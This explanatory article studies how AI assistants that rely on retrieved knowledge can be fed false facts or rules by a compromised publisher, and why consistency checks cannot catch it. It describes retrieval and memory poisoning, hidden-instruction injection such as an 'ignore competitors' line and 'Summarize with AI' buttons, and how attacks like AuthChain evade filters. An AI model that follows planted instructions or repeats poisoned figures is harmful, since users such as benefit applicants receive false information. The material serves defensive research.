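# Detecting a compromised publisher of facts or norms when an AI system's stored knowledge looks consistent

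## How an AI system comes to depend on publishers

Many AI systems answer questions, and increasingly take actions, based on material that other people publish, such as web pages, databases, policies and rules. A publisher is a person, organization or service whose statements such a system takes in. The system's knowledge store is the collection of documents, records or memories that it consults. A publisher is compromised when false content goes out through its real channel under its real credentials. This can result from a break-in, an insider, or the publisher's own intent.

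Suppose a woman asks a benefits assistant for the monthly rate of Supplemental Security Income, a US federal payment for people with little income who are old, blind or disabled. The assistant finds the responsible agency's page and answers $993. The true figure, in this example, is $943. Someone with a valid login at the agency changed one digit, and the page went out through the usual channel with the usual signature. No other document in the assistant's files gives a different rate, so a program that checks them for contradictions finds nothing. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026), a single-author preprint, uses these two figures to illustrate a hypothetical insider attack on a government assistant.

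America.gov, a US government portal launched in September 2026, draws on more than 29,000 official sources to answer questions about benefits, fees, deadlines and eligibility, according to Oberoi (2026), in *The US government now has an AI chatbot*. It only gives information for now, but forms, applications and renewals are planned from 2027, and a false figure could then end up in a filed application. In Britain, the Government Digital Service launched GOV.UK Chat in its app in May 2026, and Hargrove (2026), in *Answers in seconds, 24/7*, reported that early demand was strongest for tax, driving and transport, and benefits.

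### From publisher to answer

GOV.UK Chat is a convenient example because its makers have publicly described its parts, mainly in *GOV.UK Chat*, an official October 2025 record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The record covers a test version open to at most 2,000 users.

The path from publisher to AI system begins when a department issues a page. Everyone who uses the page after that trusts the department's staff, their logins and whatever review the text went through before release. The publisher handles that review internally, and the assistant's operator normally sees only the published page.

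In the next step, transfer, the publishing software sends a copy of each new or updated page to the assistant's search index through a message queue, a service that holds items until the receiving program collects them. Here the operator trusts the connection and the people who hold its keys. The usual safeguards are encryption and, in some systems, a digital signature. A signature can confirm who sent an item and that nobody changed it on the way, but not whether it is true.

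At ingestion, when an item enters the store, software filters pages by their metadata, which includes labels such as document type and date. The filter lets through about 100,000 of GOV.UK's more than 700,000 pages, mainly by dropping document types that are likely to contain personal data. It also favours authoritative and up-to-date sources, according to Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The operator therefore relies on whoever attached the labels. A falsified page of benefits guidance still counts as authoritative, and the recent edit makes it count as up to date.

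The software then splits each page into passages along its headings, so that each passage still makes sense when read alone. This produced roughly 700,000 passages in the test version. The operator trusts its own code at this stage, which does not check whether the figures in the passages are correct.

An embedding model, in this case one of Amazon's, turns every passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. The operator trusts the model's supplier and tests whether searches with the model return the right pages.

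When a user asks a question, the retriever converts it into a list of numbers, compares that list with those in the store and picks the closest passages. GOV.UK Chat also reorders the results using weights for different document types, which the staff drew up with content design specialists. The staff trust those weights and measure relevance, but a false passage about the right benefit is as relevant as a true one.

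In the last step before the user sees anything, a language model writes the answer. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, put the step in one line:

R = LLM(p, q, E_K(q, D))

Here q is the question, D the knowledge store, E_K(q, D) the K passages closest to the question, p the operator's standing instructions and R the response. Engineers call this arrangement retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. If someone changes one of those K passages in D, R can change even though the model, the instructions and the question stay the same.

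Operators also do most of their checking at the generation stage. GOV.UK Chat's instructions tell the model to use only GOV.UK content and to ignore what it learned in training. Another language model pass then screens the draft for tone, quality and unwanted advice. Staff score answers for "groundedness", which means that the answer keeps to the retrieved text, and for factual accuracy, which the Government Digital Service defines as agreement with GOV.UK sources. These are sensible precautions against a model that makes things up, but an answer that repeats $993 from an altered official page is grounded and, by this definition, accurate. *About GOV.UK Chat*, the guidance for users, advises them to double-check answers, and each answer links to its source pages, but a user who followed those links would find the same $993.

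Some assistants also copy what they have read into a long-term memory and consult it in later conversations, so they rely on their own earlier reading. A security specialist explains in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that a false fact can enter this memory once and come back weeks later. He recommends that every memory record its source and date, and that memories from unverified sources come up for review and expire. Without that record, a correction at the source may never reach the copy. For example, the assistant could still recall $993 after the agency restores $943 on its page and the queue delivers the new version to the index.

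A knowledge store can be a graph instead of a set of pages. Each item in a knowledge graph is a triple, made of two entities and the relation between them, such as "Supplemental Security Income – pays monthly – $943". The attack in *RAG Safety* (2025) adds a small number of false triples to such a graph. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats text collections, databases, memories and graphs as one category for security purposes, because the system fetches outside content from each of them when it answers.

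What a model learns in training is stored in its parameters, the internal numbers that training sets, and nobody can look up one benefit rate there or the document it came from. An item in a knowledge store, by contrast, has a location and usually a known source. An operator can inspect, replace or delete it. The next answer will reflect a change to the item, including one made by an attacker.

### Where the attacker stands

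Researchers call it poisoning when someone places false or harmful content where an AI system will take it in as knowledge. How hard this is to detect depends a good deal on where the attacker intervenes in the content's path to the system.

An outsider adds a document to a source that the system reads. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a store that its operator fills from Wikipedia, where the attacker edits the relevant pages. In *ToxicRAG* (2026), the outsider may add a single document for each question under attack and has no access to the retriever or to the model that answers. The paper leaves open whether a given deployment would let anyone add documents in this way, but outsiders often can when an assistant searches the open web. A journalist published a blog post falsely claiming that he was the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters, and leading assistants repeated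 it as fact within 24 hours, according to The News International's *You can easily trick AI into spreading lies, experts warn*. The weakness of an outsider's document is that its source has no standing on the subject, so an assistant that reads only official pages would never have seen the blog.

A tamperer alters an honest item in transit or inside the store. The attacker in *RAG Safety*, for example, can inspect and modify the knowledge graph. After tampering, the stored copy no longer matches what the publisher issued, so anyone who compares the two will find the discrepancy.

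Comparing a stored copy with the publisher's original is useless when the publisher is compromised, because the original is false too. Patil defines an adversary who holds valid credentials, either as an insider or by controlling the source, and changes numbers in documents that are otherwise in order. The altered document arrives through the expected channel, in the expected format and with a valid signature, from a publisher that has been honest before. An operator who has built controls to keep strangers out has no reason to stop it. The publisher may also be the only body entitled to state the figure. Other documents then copy the figure from it, so their agreement is little extra evidence that the figure is correct, and a careful attacker can change the related pages to match.

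Real cases do not always fit one position. In September 2026 Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* described scammers who post false customer-service numbers for airlines, banks and travel sites, sometimes on government and university websites, where AI assistants pick them up. The researchers had detected active campaigns against 374 brands. An earlier Gizmodo article covered a similar report by the security company Aurascape about false numbers on compromised .gov and .edu sites, though Gizmodo's own quick test did not reproduce the effect. These scammers are outsiders who post under a trusted web address, and an assistant that trusts everything under that address will treat their posts as official. The assistant can still find the right number on the airline's own website, but it could not rely on that site if the airline itself were the compromised publisher.

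Xu and colleagues sorted 135 studies by the point on the path that each one addresses. Of the 64 studies mainly about attacks, 42 involve placing false content in the store before retrieval. Of the 56 mainly about defences, 4 address that point, focusing on the integrity and provenance of the store. The counts measure published research, not how often attacks occur, but they suggest that most proposed defences act after false content has entered the store.

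### Facts, norms and hidden instructions

False content can concern facts or norms, which need different tests. A fact is a statement that is true or false of the world, so evidence from the world can settle it. A norm is a rule, policy or standard that is valid because an authority adopted it. The benefit rate involves both. Bank records would show what the agency actually pays each month, which is a fact, but they can't establish what it owes, which is a norm, because the agency might be paying the wrong amount. Testing a norm requires the record of what the authority adopted, and if the compromised publisher also keeps that record, the test is not independent of the publisher.

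Some knowledge stores contain almost only norms. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) deals with networks of battlefield devices, where the system retrieves mission rules from a knowledge base organized into fixed policy categories. A false entry there changes what the system treats as permitted or required.

False content of either kind differs from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a document and the model follows it as if it came from the user. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, illustrates the difference with two versions of a ticket seller's web page. One offers airline tickets for £100 and includes an instruction for the agent to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper. The other offers the same tickets and promises a 90% refund after three days. A filter that looks for commands could detect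 the instruction on the first page. The second page contains only a statement about refunds, and its wording doesn't show whether the statement is true or the seller is committing fraud.

Schlichtkrull tested how 19 models handle such statements, using 60 invented scenarios in which a search had returned a deceptive document. Each model was asked whether to include the document in a summary for the user. With no added protection, the most cautious model included 37 of the 60 documents and the least cautious included 59. The figures are a poor guide to the systems of late 2026, because a language model drafted the scenarios and the models tested date from 2025 or before. Newer models still face the same difficulty, since better reading ability helps little when a false statement is plausible and the model has nothing to compare it with.

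The two techniques can also work together. Microsoft (2026) described "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages that carry a hidden instruction to the reader's assistant. In its example, the instruction makes the assistant remember that a certain company is the best provider of cloud computing. After the brief injection, an ordinary sentence of praise stays in memory, with no command in it. Microsoft observed many such attempts in real use, whereas the specialist in IT Pro considers memory poisoning mainly a demonstration by researchers so far. Both may be right, since promoting a product is a modest use of the technique and not every attempt succeeds.

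### Counting successes and false alarms

Studies of poisoning mainly report two rates. One is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the system gives the answer or takes the action the attacker wanted. If an attacker targets 100 questions and gets the chosen false answer to 60 of them, the rate is 60%.

An attack's measured success rate depends heavily on what counts as obtaining the attacker's answer. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, put 100 questions to a RAG system after planting one false passage for each. The attacker's answer appeared somewhere in 60 of the responses, but a language model judged that only 35 endorsed it, with 9 more uncertain. A response that mentions the false answer in order to reject it counts as a success for the attacker under the first method but not the second. An unchanged count can also hide changes in individual responses.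 With one defence switched on, 20 responses lost the attacker's answer and 20 others gained it, so the count stayed at 60. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 by hand and confirmed 16 of the losses but only 6 of the gains.

A check's false positive rate is the share of honest items that it wrongly flags. Even a low rate can be unworkable in a large store. Suppose a store holds 700,000 passages, about as many as GOV.UK Chat held, and ten of them are false. A check that catches nine of the ten, with a false positive rate of 1%, also flags about 7,000 honest passages. Staff would have to review nearly 780 flagged passages, on average, for each false one they found. A stricter threshold shortens the list but misses more false passages. Honest publishers also change benefit rates and tax thresholds every year, so a check that reacts to any changed number will flag every lawful update to these figures.

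An operator can use four kinds of check to catch a compromised publisher. A content check looks for contradictions, odd wording or unusual embeddings in an item and its neighbours in the store. A comparison with other sources shows whether any that did not copy from the publisher give the same figure or rule. A provenance check establishes who issued an item, when, and whether anyone has altered it since. An audit tests items from the store against outside evidence that the publisher does not control, such as payments actually made or an independently held record of what an authority adopted.

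## What agreement inside a knowledge store can show

When two items in a knowledge store contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong, so searching for contradictions is a sensible way to find errors. Whether it is reasonable to treat a store without contradictions as probably correct depends on who wrote the items and how they came to agree.

### Two worlds with the same store

The assistant that answers $993 could have the same knowledge store, word for word, in two different situations. In one, the agency has set the monthly rate at $993 and lists that rate on its pages. In the other, the rate is $943, but someone who controls the agency's publishing system has written $993 on the benefit page and changed every related page to match.

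Any check that reads only the store has the same input in both worlds, so it gives the same result. This includes content checks and asking a language model whether the pages seem plausible. If the check involves chance, as a language model's answer often does, the probability of an alarm is the same in both worlds. We can write this probability as a(S), where S is the store, because it depends on nothing outside S.

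The argument extends from one store to many. Suppose a compromised publisher produces each possible store exactly as often as an honest publisher would. The share of falsified stores that a check catches then equals its false positive rate, so the check does no better than flagging stores at random at that rate. To catch 90% of falsified stores, an operator must accept alarms on 90% of honest ones. This holds however the check works, so a better language model doesn't help.

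The argument assumes that a compromised publisher can write whatever an honest one might have written. Careless attackers do not manage this. Someone who changes the monthly rate to $993 may forget a page that gives the yearly total as $11,316, which is twelve times $943. The increase since last year may no longer match the percentage in a press release, or the new page may lack a reference number that the agency's staff always add. An attacker who needs to publish something implausible, such as a monthly rate of $9,430, cannot write only what an honest publisher might have written.

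These slips help detection to the extent that they are more common in falsified stores than in honest ones. If 40% of falsified stores contain a mismatched yearly total and 2% of honest ones do, a check for that mismatch catches 40% of the falsified stores at a false positive rate of 2%. For any check, the gap between these two rates is at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that honest and compromised publishing give to any set of possible stores. Every slip that an attacker corrects can reduce this distance, and it reaches zero when honest and compromised publishing are equally likely to produce any given store. A content check's measured detection rate therefore depends a good deal on how careful the simulated attacker was.

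### What one publisher's word is worth

The agency's page is still evidence for the figure because the publisher may be honest, even though the store's consistency adds no further evidence. A short calculation shows how strong the page's evidence is.

Suppose the rate can only be $943 or $993, and the operator considers them equally likely before reading anything. The publisher is compromised with probability 0.05. An honest publisher states the true figure and a compromised one states the false figure. The page lists $993.

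If the rate really is $993, the page says so only when the publisher is honest, which has probability 0.95. If the rate is $943, the page says $993 only when the publisher is compromised, which has probability 0.05. Bayes' theorem tells the operator to multiply the earlier odds by the ratio of these two numbers:

odds after = odds before × (0.95 / 0.05) = 1 × 19

Odds of 19 to 1 are a probability of 19/20, or 95%.

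If the operator adds 49 more pages from the same agency, all consistent with $993, the two probabilities are still 0.95 and 0.05, and the operator's confidence stays at 95%. This is because an honest publisher would make all fifty pages agree on the true figure, and a careful compromised one would make them all agree on the false figure. For the same reason, a retriever that returns five of these passages instead of one gives the language model no additional evidence.

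The starting odds matter as well. If last year's rate and the usual size of increases suggested a one-in-ten chance that the figure was $993, the odds before reading are 1 to 9. The same page raises them to 19 to 9, or only about 68%.

A second publisher that learned the rate separately adds much more evidence than the 49 pages. If it is also compromised with probability 0.05, independently of the agency, the likelihood ratio when both say $993 is 0.95² / 0.05², or 361. Starting from even odds, the probability that the rate is $993 is then about 99.7%.

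Two real publishers may share a login provider, a data supplier or an owner, in which case one break-in can compromise both. Suppose each still has a 5% chance of being compromised, and b is the probability that both are compromised at once. The probability that both are honest is then 1 − 0.05 − 0.05 + b, so the ratio becomes (0.90 + b) / b.

| Probability that both are compromised | Odds when both say $993 | Probability that $993 is right |
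|---|---|---|
| 0.25% (independent) | 361 to 1 | 99.7% |
| 0.5% | 181 to 1 | 99.5% |
| 1% | 91 to 1 | 98.9% |
| 2.5% | 37 to 1 | 97.4% |
| 5% (always together) | 19 to 1 | 95% |

Even a 1% chance of joint compromise cuts the odds to a quarter of what they would be with independent publishers. In the last row, the two publishers are only ever compromised together, so the operator learns no more from asking both than from asking one.

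Adding publishers doesn't necessarily fix this. Suppose a single event with probability 1% would compromise all of them at once, and otherwise each is compromised separately with probability 4%. Unanimous agreement on $993 then gives odds of about 79 to 1 that the figure is correct with two publishers and 87 to 1 with three, but only 66 to 1 with ten and 44 to 1 with twenty. Without the shared event, at least one of twenty publishers would probably have been compromised separately and disagreed, so complete agreement starts to point towards the shared event. These percentages are illustrative assumptions, and estimating how far real sources copy from one another requires separate methods.

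### Coherence and truth in philosophy

Philosophers have long argued about the same problem in a person's beliefs. According to coherentism, a belief is justified by fitting together with the person's other beliefs, and no belief has to serve as a foundation for the rest. Erik Olsson's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out two traditional objections. The isolation objection is that coherence is internal to the system, so it is unclear why it should be a guide to the world outside. The alternative systems objection is that for any coherent system there could be another that is just as coherent and incompatible with it. The two-worlds argument is close to the alternative systems objection applied to databases, except that the rival systems contain the same sentences and the world varies.

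In 1946 the American philosopher C. I. Lewis explained that when several rather unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, their agreement can make it highly probable, even if each report supports it only slightly. False witnesses could have told so many other stories that they would be unlikely to agree by chance. Lewis compared such a coincidence to drawing marbles from a very large number and getting the only white one every time.

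The calculation with two possible rates leaves this effect out. Suppose there are eleven equally likely figures and a compromised publisher picks one of the ten false ones at random. If two independent publishers agree, the odds that their figure is true are 3,610 to 1. If a single attacker controlled both whenever either was compromised, both would publish the same false figure, and the odds would fall back to 19 to 1.

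Lewis's conclusion depends on the witnesses reporting independently and on each report having some credibility of its own. *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (Olsson, 2002) recounts his argument for independence. If invented agreement were evidence, unreliable reporters could serve the truth by meeting to adjust their stories, which Lewis thought absurd.

Laurence BonJour, then a leading coherentist, accepted the independence condition in 1985 but rejected the credibility condition. He held that enough agreement among independent witnesses would support their story even if no single report did. Olsson, generalizing a proof by Michael Huemer, argued that this is impossible in probability theory. He took independence to mean that, once we know whether the reported facts are true, one report doesn't change the probability of another. For example, when every report answers the same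 question with two possible answers, a report from a publisher that is compromised half the time has a ratio of 0.5 / 0.5, or 1, and a hundred such reports still multiply to 1. If the probability of compromise is 0.4, each report contributes a factor of only 1.5, but ten independent publishers who agree raise even odds to about 58 to 1. Under this definition of independence, Lewis was therefore right on both points, because agreement can only amplify credibility that the reports already have.

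Coherentists have questioned how the proof represents their view. William Roche's *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* reads BonJour as requiring only that a single report leave the claim at a probability of one half. Such a report can still be informative. If the claim started at one in ten, a report that raises it to one half has a likelihood ratio of 9, and a second independent report of the same quality raises it to 90%. Roche's reading escapes the proof, but it classes a report as lacking credibility even when the report has made a claim five times as probable. Huemer later withdrew his own argument and proposed different definitions of independence and of lacking credibility. These definitions allow agreement to support a claim, but he did not show that they guarantee it. Ted Poston has argued that the difficulty comes from the probabilistic framework and does not arise for Paul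 Thagard's theory, in which beliefs cohere by explaining one another. However, Thagard's theory gives reports of observation some acceptability of their own, so it too relies on something besides coherence.

A separate dispute began in 1994, when Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that making a set of beliefs more coherent often makes it less likely that all of them are true. In their example, a detective has good evidence that Mr Dunnit committed a murder, but a credible witness saw him 200 miles away at the time. The detective then finds evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin. Adding the belief in a twin removes the conflict and makes the set more coherent, but it is also one more belief that could be false, so the probability that all of them are true goes down.

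An attacker could use a similar addition in a knowledge store. Suppose two pages give $943 and $993 for the same year, and a content check flags the contradiction. An attacker who controls the publisher could add a notice of a mid-year increase, which would reconcile the two figures and make the store look more consistent than before.

Merricks's *On Behalf of the Coherentist* (1995) accepted Klein and Warfield's result about whole sets but argued that it should not worry coherentists, because what counts is the probability of each single belief. The operator of a benefits assistant would probably agree, since a user asks about one rate and not about the entire store. Luc Bovens and Olsson objected that Klein and Warfield had compared the probabilities of the claims alone, although the detective also knows that somebody reported each of them. With the reports included, a larger and more coherent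 set can be more probable than the smaller one. This helps the case for the notice of a mid-year increase only if the notice comes from a publisher whose reports are evidence in their own right, which rules out the publisher that issued the false page.

In *Coherence and truth conducive justification* (1999), Charles Cross replied that the argument does not apply to BonJour's theory. On Cross's reading, as Olsson summarizes it, BonJour requires beliefs to have stayed coherent over time as new observations came in. Olsson suspected that the observations, rather than the coherence, provided all the support for those beliefs. A similar suspicion would apply to a store that has stayed consistent for years, unless information from outside its publishers could have disrupted that consistency.

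The strongest negative results concern whether more coherence means a higher probability of truth when everything else is equal. Answering that requires a measure of coherence, and there are several. The overlap measure divides the probability that all the claims are true by the probability that at least one is. Tomoji Shogenji's measure divides the probability that all are true by the product of their separate probabilities. If there are ten equally likely rates and two publishers both say $993, the overlap measure gives 1 and Shogenji's gives 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1), which is 10. If both say only that the rate is one of the same five figures, the overlap measure again gives 1 and Shogenji's gives 2. Shogenji's measure gives higher scores to more specific agreement, but Olsson found a simple case where a higher score doesn't mean a higher probability of truth. Two reports of something certain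 score only 1, yet they are more likely to be true than two reports of $993.

Two books showed that the problem is general. In 2003, Bovens and Stephan Hartmann constructed two sets of three claims each and assumed that the sources were independent, individually credible and equally reliable. One set was more probable when the sources' reliability was low, and the other when it was high. So whichever set scores as more coherent on a given measure, the other is more likely to be true at some level of reliability. In *Against Coherence* (2005), Olsson reached a similar conclusion by considering two independent, credible witnesses who say the same thing. He fixed the initial probability that the witnesses are reliable but let the starting probability of their story vary, whereas Bovens and Hartmann fixed both. He also allowed confidence in the witnesses to change as their reports came in. In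 this case, every coherence measure that depends on the probabilities at all will sometimes give the less probable story the higher score.

These theorems rule out a general link between coherence and truth, but coherence may still be a decent rule of thumb. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, greater coherence went with greater probability in most cases in Staffan Angere's computer simulations, for almost every established measure. Olsson and Stefan Schubert found that under some measures coherence can indicate that the sources are reliable, although Schubert later proved that this doesn't hold in general either. Other critics dispute what the theorems hold fixed, but holding too much fixed makes the link between coherence and truth true by definition. There is also wide agreement that incoherence is often a good reason to reconsider one's beliefs, which supports searching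 a store for contradictions.

No operator can convert a store's coherence score into a probability of truth without knowing how reliable the publishers are and how they are connected. The results more favorable to coherence don't help much against a compromised publisher either, because Lewis and BonJour were both writing about independent witnesses, and a publisher that writes all the pages is a single witness.

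### How a few reference facts break the tie

If agreement can only amplify existing credibility, an operator needs some credibility from elsewhere. Reference facts, which are claims checked against evidence outside the store, can supply it. For example, an independently held copy of the decision that set the benefit rate would show $993 in the honest world and $943 in the invented one. An operator could check that copy to tell apart two stores that they could not distinguish by reading the stores themselves.

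Checking everything this way would take too much work, so it matters how much a few checks can establish. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, studied this for crowdsourcing, where a manager pays many people to do small tasks. In the simplest version, n workers rate n items, and each item has a true quality between 0 and 1. At least a fraction α of the workers are reliable, meaning that their ratings match the manager's on average and their errors are independent. The others may be in the majority and may do anything, including collude with full knowledge of how the reliable workers behave. The manager wants to find the best fraction β of the items and can rate a few items personally.

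When fewer than half the workers are reliable, the manager's own ratings are necessary. Dishonest workers could imitate the reliable ones exactly, except that they shuffle which item gets which rating. Both groups would then be equally consistent, and the manager couldn't tell from the workers' ratings which group to believe. This is the two-worlds argument applied to groups of raters instead of stores.

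With the manager's ratings, the problem has a solution. Let ε be the loss of quality that the manager is willing to accept. The theorem requires each worker to rate a number of randomly assigned items on the order of

1 / (β α³ ε⁴)

and the manager to rate a number on the order of

log(1 / (αβε)) / (β ε²)

Then, with probability at least 99%, the manager can pick βn items whose average quality is at most ε below that of the best βn. Neither each worker's load nor the manager's grows with n, so the manager's effort is the same for ten thousand items as for ten million. The formulas omit constant factors, so they show how the work scales but not its actual amount. Halving ε multiplies each worker's load by 16 and the manager's by a little more than four.

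Reliable workers roughly agree on the ranking, so they form a group of at least αn people. At most 1/α separate groups can be that large, which means five if a fifth of the workers are reliable. The manager rates a few randomly chosen items and keeps the large group that best fits those ratings. In practice, two workers will seldom have rated the same item, so the algorithm first has to estimate the missing ratings from the overall pattern.

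The manager rates items after the workers have submitted their ratings, so dishonest workers can't adapt to the manager's. An operator who uses reference facts needs the same precaution, because a publisher that knows which items the operator will check can keep those items accurate.

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, extended the approach to data in general. An algorithm receives n data points, of which a fraction α come from the distribution of interest and the rest can be anything. If half the data are real, the fake half may be a copy of the real half shifted by a large amount. No algorithm can then determine which half is real, but it can report both possibilities. The paper calls a problem list-decodable when an efficient algorithm can return a short list of answers with a guarantee that at least one is accurate.

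Estimating an average is a case in point. Suppose the real data have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, and there are at least d/α data points, where d is the number of quantities measured for each. With high probability the algorithm then returns a list whose length is on the order of 1/α. At least one entry on it lies within a distance on the order of

σ √( log(2/α) / α )

of the true average. If only a tenth of the data are real, this comes to about 5.5σ times an unspecified constant. The result is possible because fake data that resemble the real data can shift the answer only a little, and fake data far enough away to shift it a lot form a cluster of their own.

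A learner can then use trusted data to select an answer from the list. Charikar and colleagues call this the semi-verified model, in which someone has checked that a small set of points comes from the real distribution. Choosing among m candidates takes on the order of log(m) verified points. For example, if each check ruled out half of the remaining candidates, three checks would be enough to choose among eight. For some problems, a single verified point is enough for a useful answer. The method works only if a meaningful share of the untrusted data is real, since otherwise it contains no information for the verified points to help recover.

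Even a good choice from the list is only as accurate as the entries on it. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier algorithms could produce only low-accuracy lists, so a learner that used trusted points to choose from them ended up with a large error. It also cites the best way to combine trusted and untrusted data as an open question in recent work.

### A publisher that lies only once

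Both theorems concern a collection as a whole, so they do not rule out an attack that falsifies only one item. If the manager picks 1,000 items and one that should have been perfect is worthless, the average quality falls by 0.001, which the guarantee permits whenever ε is at least 0.001.

Lowering ε doesn't solve this problem. Ruling out even one such item among the βn selected requires ε below 1/(βn). The manager's share of the work grows with 1/(βε²), which reaches βn² when ε is 1/(βn). With 1,000 selected items, that is about 1,000 ratings for every item in the entire collection, ignoring the constant and the logarithm. If one careful check could settle an item's quality, the manager would find the lie much sooner by checking every item once.

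Averages are just as insensitive. If an attacker raises one of 1,000 benefit rates by $50, a person who applies for that benefit gets a figure that is $50 too high, but the average rate rises by only five cents. The bound in Charikar and colleagues permits an error in the average on the scale of the natural spread among the rates.

The grouping step can help the attacker. A publisher that lies once agrees with honest publishers on almost every item, so it ends up in their group, and each reference check it passes gives the operator another reason to trust it. Many official figures have only one original source, so there is nothing to group. Only one agency issues the Supplemental Security Income rate, for example, so the share of honest original sources for that figure is either 100% or zero.

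Ten random reference checks among 1,000 items have a 1% chance of including a single false one. Internal consistency can raise that chance indirectly, because an attacker who wants $993 to agree with the yearly total, the rate for couples and the worked examples has to falsify those as well. If that takes 20 false items in all, ten random checks have about an 18% chance of including at least one. If the attacker leaves the related pages alone to avoid this, a content check can find the contradictions. A false telephone number may need no supporting changes, in which case neither effect helps the operator.

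## How false facts pass checks of the content

Content checks can search for contradictions, examine a passage's wording or embedding, or use a language model to rate the passage as evidence. They all rely on some difference between false and honest passages, and attackers have found ways to remove most of these differences.

### What each check needs

Filters for odd wording usually measure perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text's words poorly. They can work only if poisoned text reads less naturally than honest text. Zhang and colleagues included a perplexity filter in their benchmark of 13 poisoning attacks and 7 defences. On Natural Questions, a collection of real search-engine questions, the filter changed the success rate of each of the seven attacks that aim at a particular false answer by at most two percentage points. Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026),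 in *TRIS*, point out that text written by a language model is often more fluent than genuine web pages, so a perplexity filter may have nothing to detect.

An embedding filter groups the retrieved passages by similarity and removes those outside the main group. This works only if the false passages differ from the accurate ones and are fewer. If a compromised publisher wrote most of the pages on a subject, its passages may form the main group, and the filter would remove the accurate ones. A page with one changed digit may also have almost the same embedding as the original.

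A contradiction check compares passages with one another or with what a language model learned in training. It can catch a false statement only if one of those sources still contains a true statement that clearly conflicts with it.

Operators can also ask the model to judge the evidence it uses. To detect a false fact, the model needs either relevant knowledge or a visible reason for doubt in the passage. If it has neither, it can do no better than any other check that reads only the store.

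### Filters against repeated text

PoisonedRAG, an early attack on RAG systems by Zou and colleagues, left several of these signals in place. One part of each false text resembled the user's question so that the retriever would pick it, and another part stated the false answer. Munir and colleagues recount that five such texts per question were enough for a success rate above 90%. Zhang and colleagues measured lower rates for the same attack, from 62% on Natural Questions to 91% on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. They attribute the difference to the language model, since the one used in the original study is no longer available.

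TrustRAG and TRIS are two defences against this kind of attack. Munir and colleagues describe TrustRAG as scoring each passage for trustworthiness and reordering the passages accordingly, with an optional check by a language model. Their own system, TRIS, described in a September 2026 preprint, works between the retriever and the model that writes the answer. It uses a second model to compute new embeddings for 50 retrieved passages, sorts the passages into three clusters and keeps the largest cluster. It then compares the question with the first 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of each remaining passage and drops the passage if the overlap exceeds 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

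The last step in TRIS is slow, so by default it runs only when the first two disagree. A language model answers the question from memory, then summarizes each passage's claim and marks it as compatible with that answer, contradictory or uncertain. TRIS drops any passage that strongly contradicts the model's answer, unless there is evidence of a legitimate update.

Munir and colleagues tested the system on 100 questions from each of three collections, with five false passages per question. The collections included HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, and MS MARCO, which contains web searches. GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, wrote the answers.

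| Question collection | Attack success, no defence | Attack success with TrustRAG | Attack success with TRIS | Correct answers with TRIS under attack | Correct answers with no attack or defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 67% | 2% | 3% | 74% | 76% |
| HotpotQA | 87% | 11% | 14% | 58% | 74% |
| MS MARCO | 64% | 20% | 4% | 76% | 82% |

These results are good, but on Natural Questions they depend mostly on the filter that compares words. That filter alone lowered attack success from 67% to 4%, while clustering alone lowered it only to 33%. The researchers then had the simulated attacker reword the question instead of repeating it. On average, 4.97 of the five false passages still reached the top 50, and the word filter now removed only one passage per hundred questions. With both clustering and the word filter in place, the attack succeeded 32% of the time.

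Switching on the language model check reduced that figure to 15% and raised the share of correct answers from 43% to 61%, but added 16 to 19 seconds per question. TrustRAG with its own language model check performed about as well against reworded attacks. That comparison used only 30 questions, and Munir and colleagues withdrew any claim that TRIS was better against such attacks.

The language model check also depends on what the model learned in training. When Munir and colleagues asked ten questions about events after the model's training, it abstained on all ten. This design is sensible, because the check removed none of the 50 honest passages and the other two filters caught all 30 false ones. But a benefits assistant would have the same gap every year, because a model trained before the agency set the new rate has no record of whether it is $943 or $993. The word filter wouldn't help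 either, because it looks for a copied question and an altered official page doesn't contain one.

When the retriever returned only five passages, clustering became unreliable and the attack succeeded 85% to 93% of the time. Zhang and colleagues retrieved five by default.

### One document instead of five

An attacker can avoid repetition by writing a single good document. *One Shot Dominance* (2025) presents such an attack, AuthChain. Its document covers all the elements of the question and how they are related, which helps it rank highly in a search. It also cites a suitable institution and a recent date to support the false answer. AuthChain's documents had an average perplexity of 33.4, compared with 69.9 for PoisonedRAG's and 381.1 for those from HijackRAG, which inserts commands. A filter for odd wording would therefore be more likely to catch the older attacks.

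The researchers added one document for each of 100 questions from the same three collections and tested six models. They also tried two defences that rely on the model's judgement. InstructRAG has the model choose an answer based on the supporting reasons in the retrieved documents, and AstuteRAG has it combine those documents with its own knowledge and check them against each other. The table gives attack success averaged over the three collections.

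| Model | No defence | InstructRAG | AstuteRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 79% | 54% | 43% |
| GPT-4 | 82% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 31% | 30% |
| Llama3-8B | 80% | 47% | 39% |
| Llama3-70B | 84% | 44% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83% | 31% | 19% |

Both defences helped every model, but nearly one attack in five still succeeded against even the best combination. InstructRAG looks for well-supported answers, and AuthChain's document is written to appear well supported.

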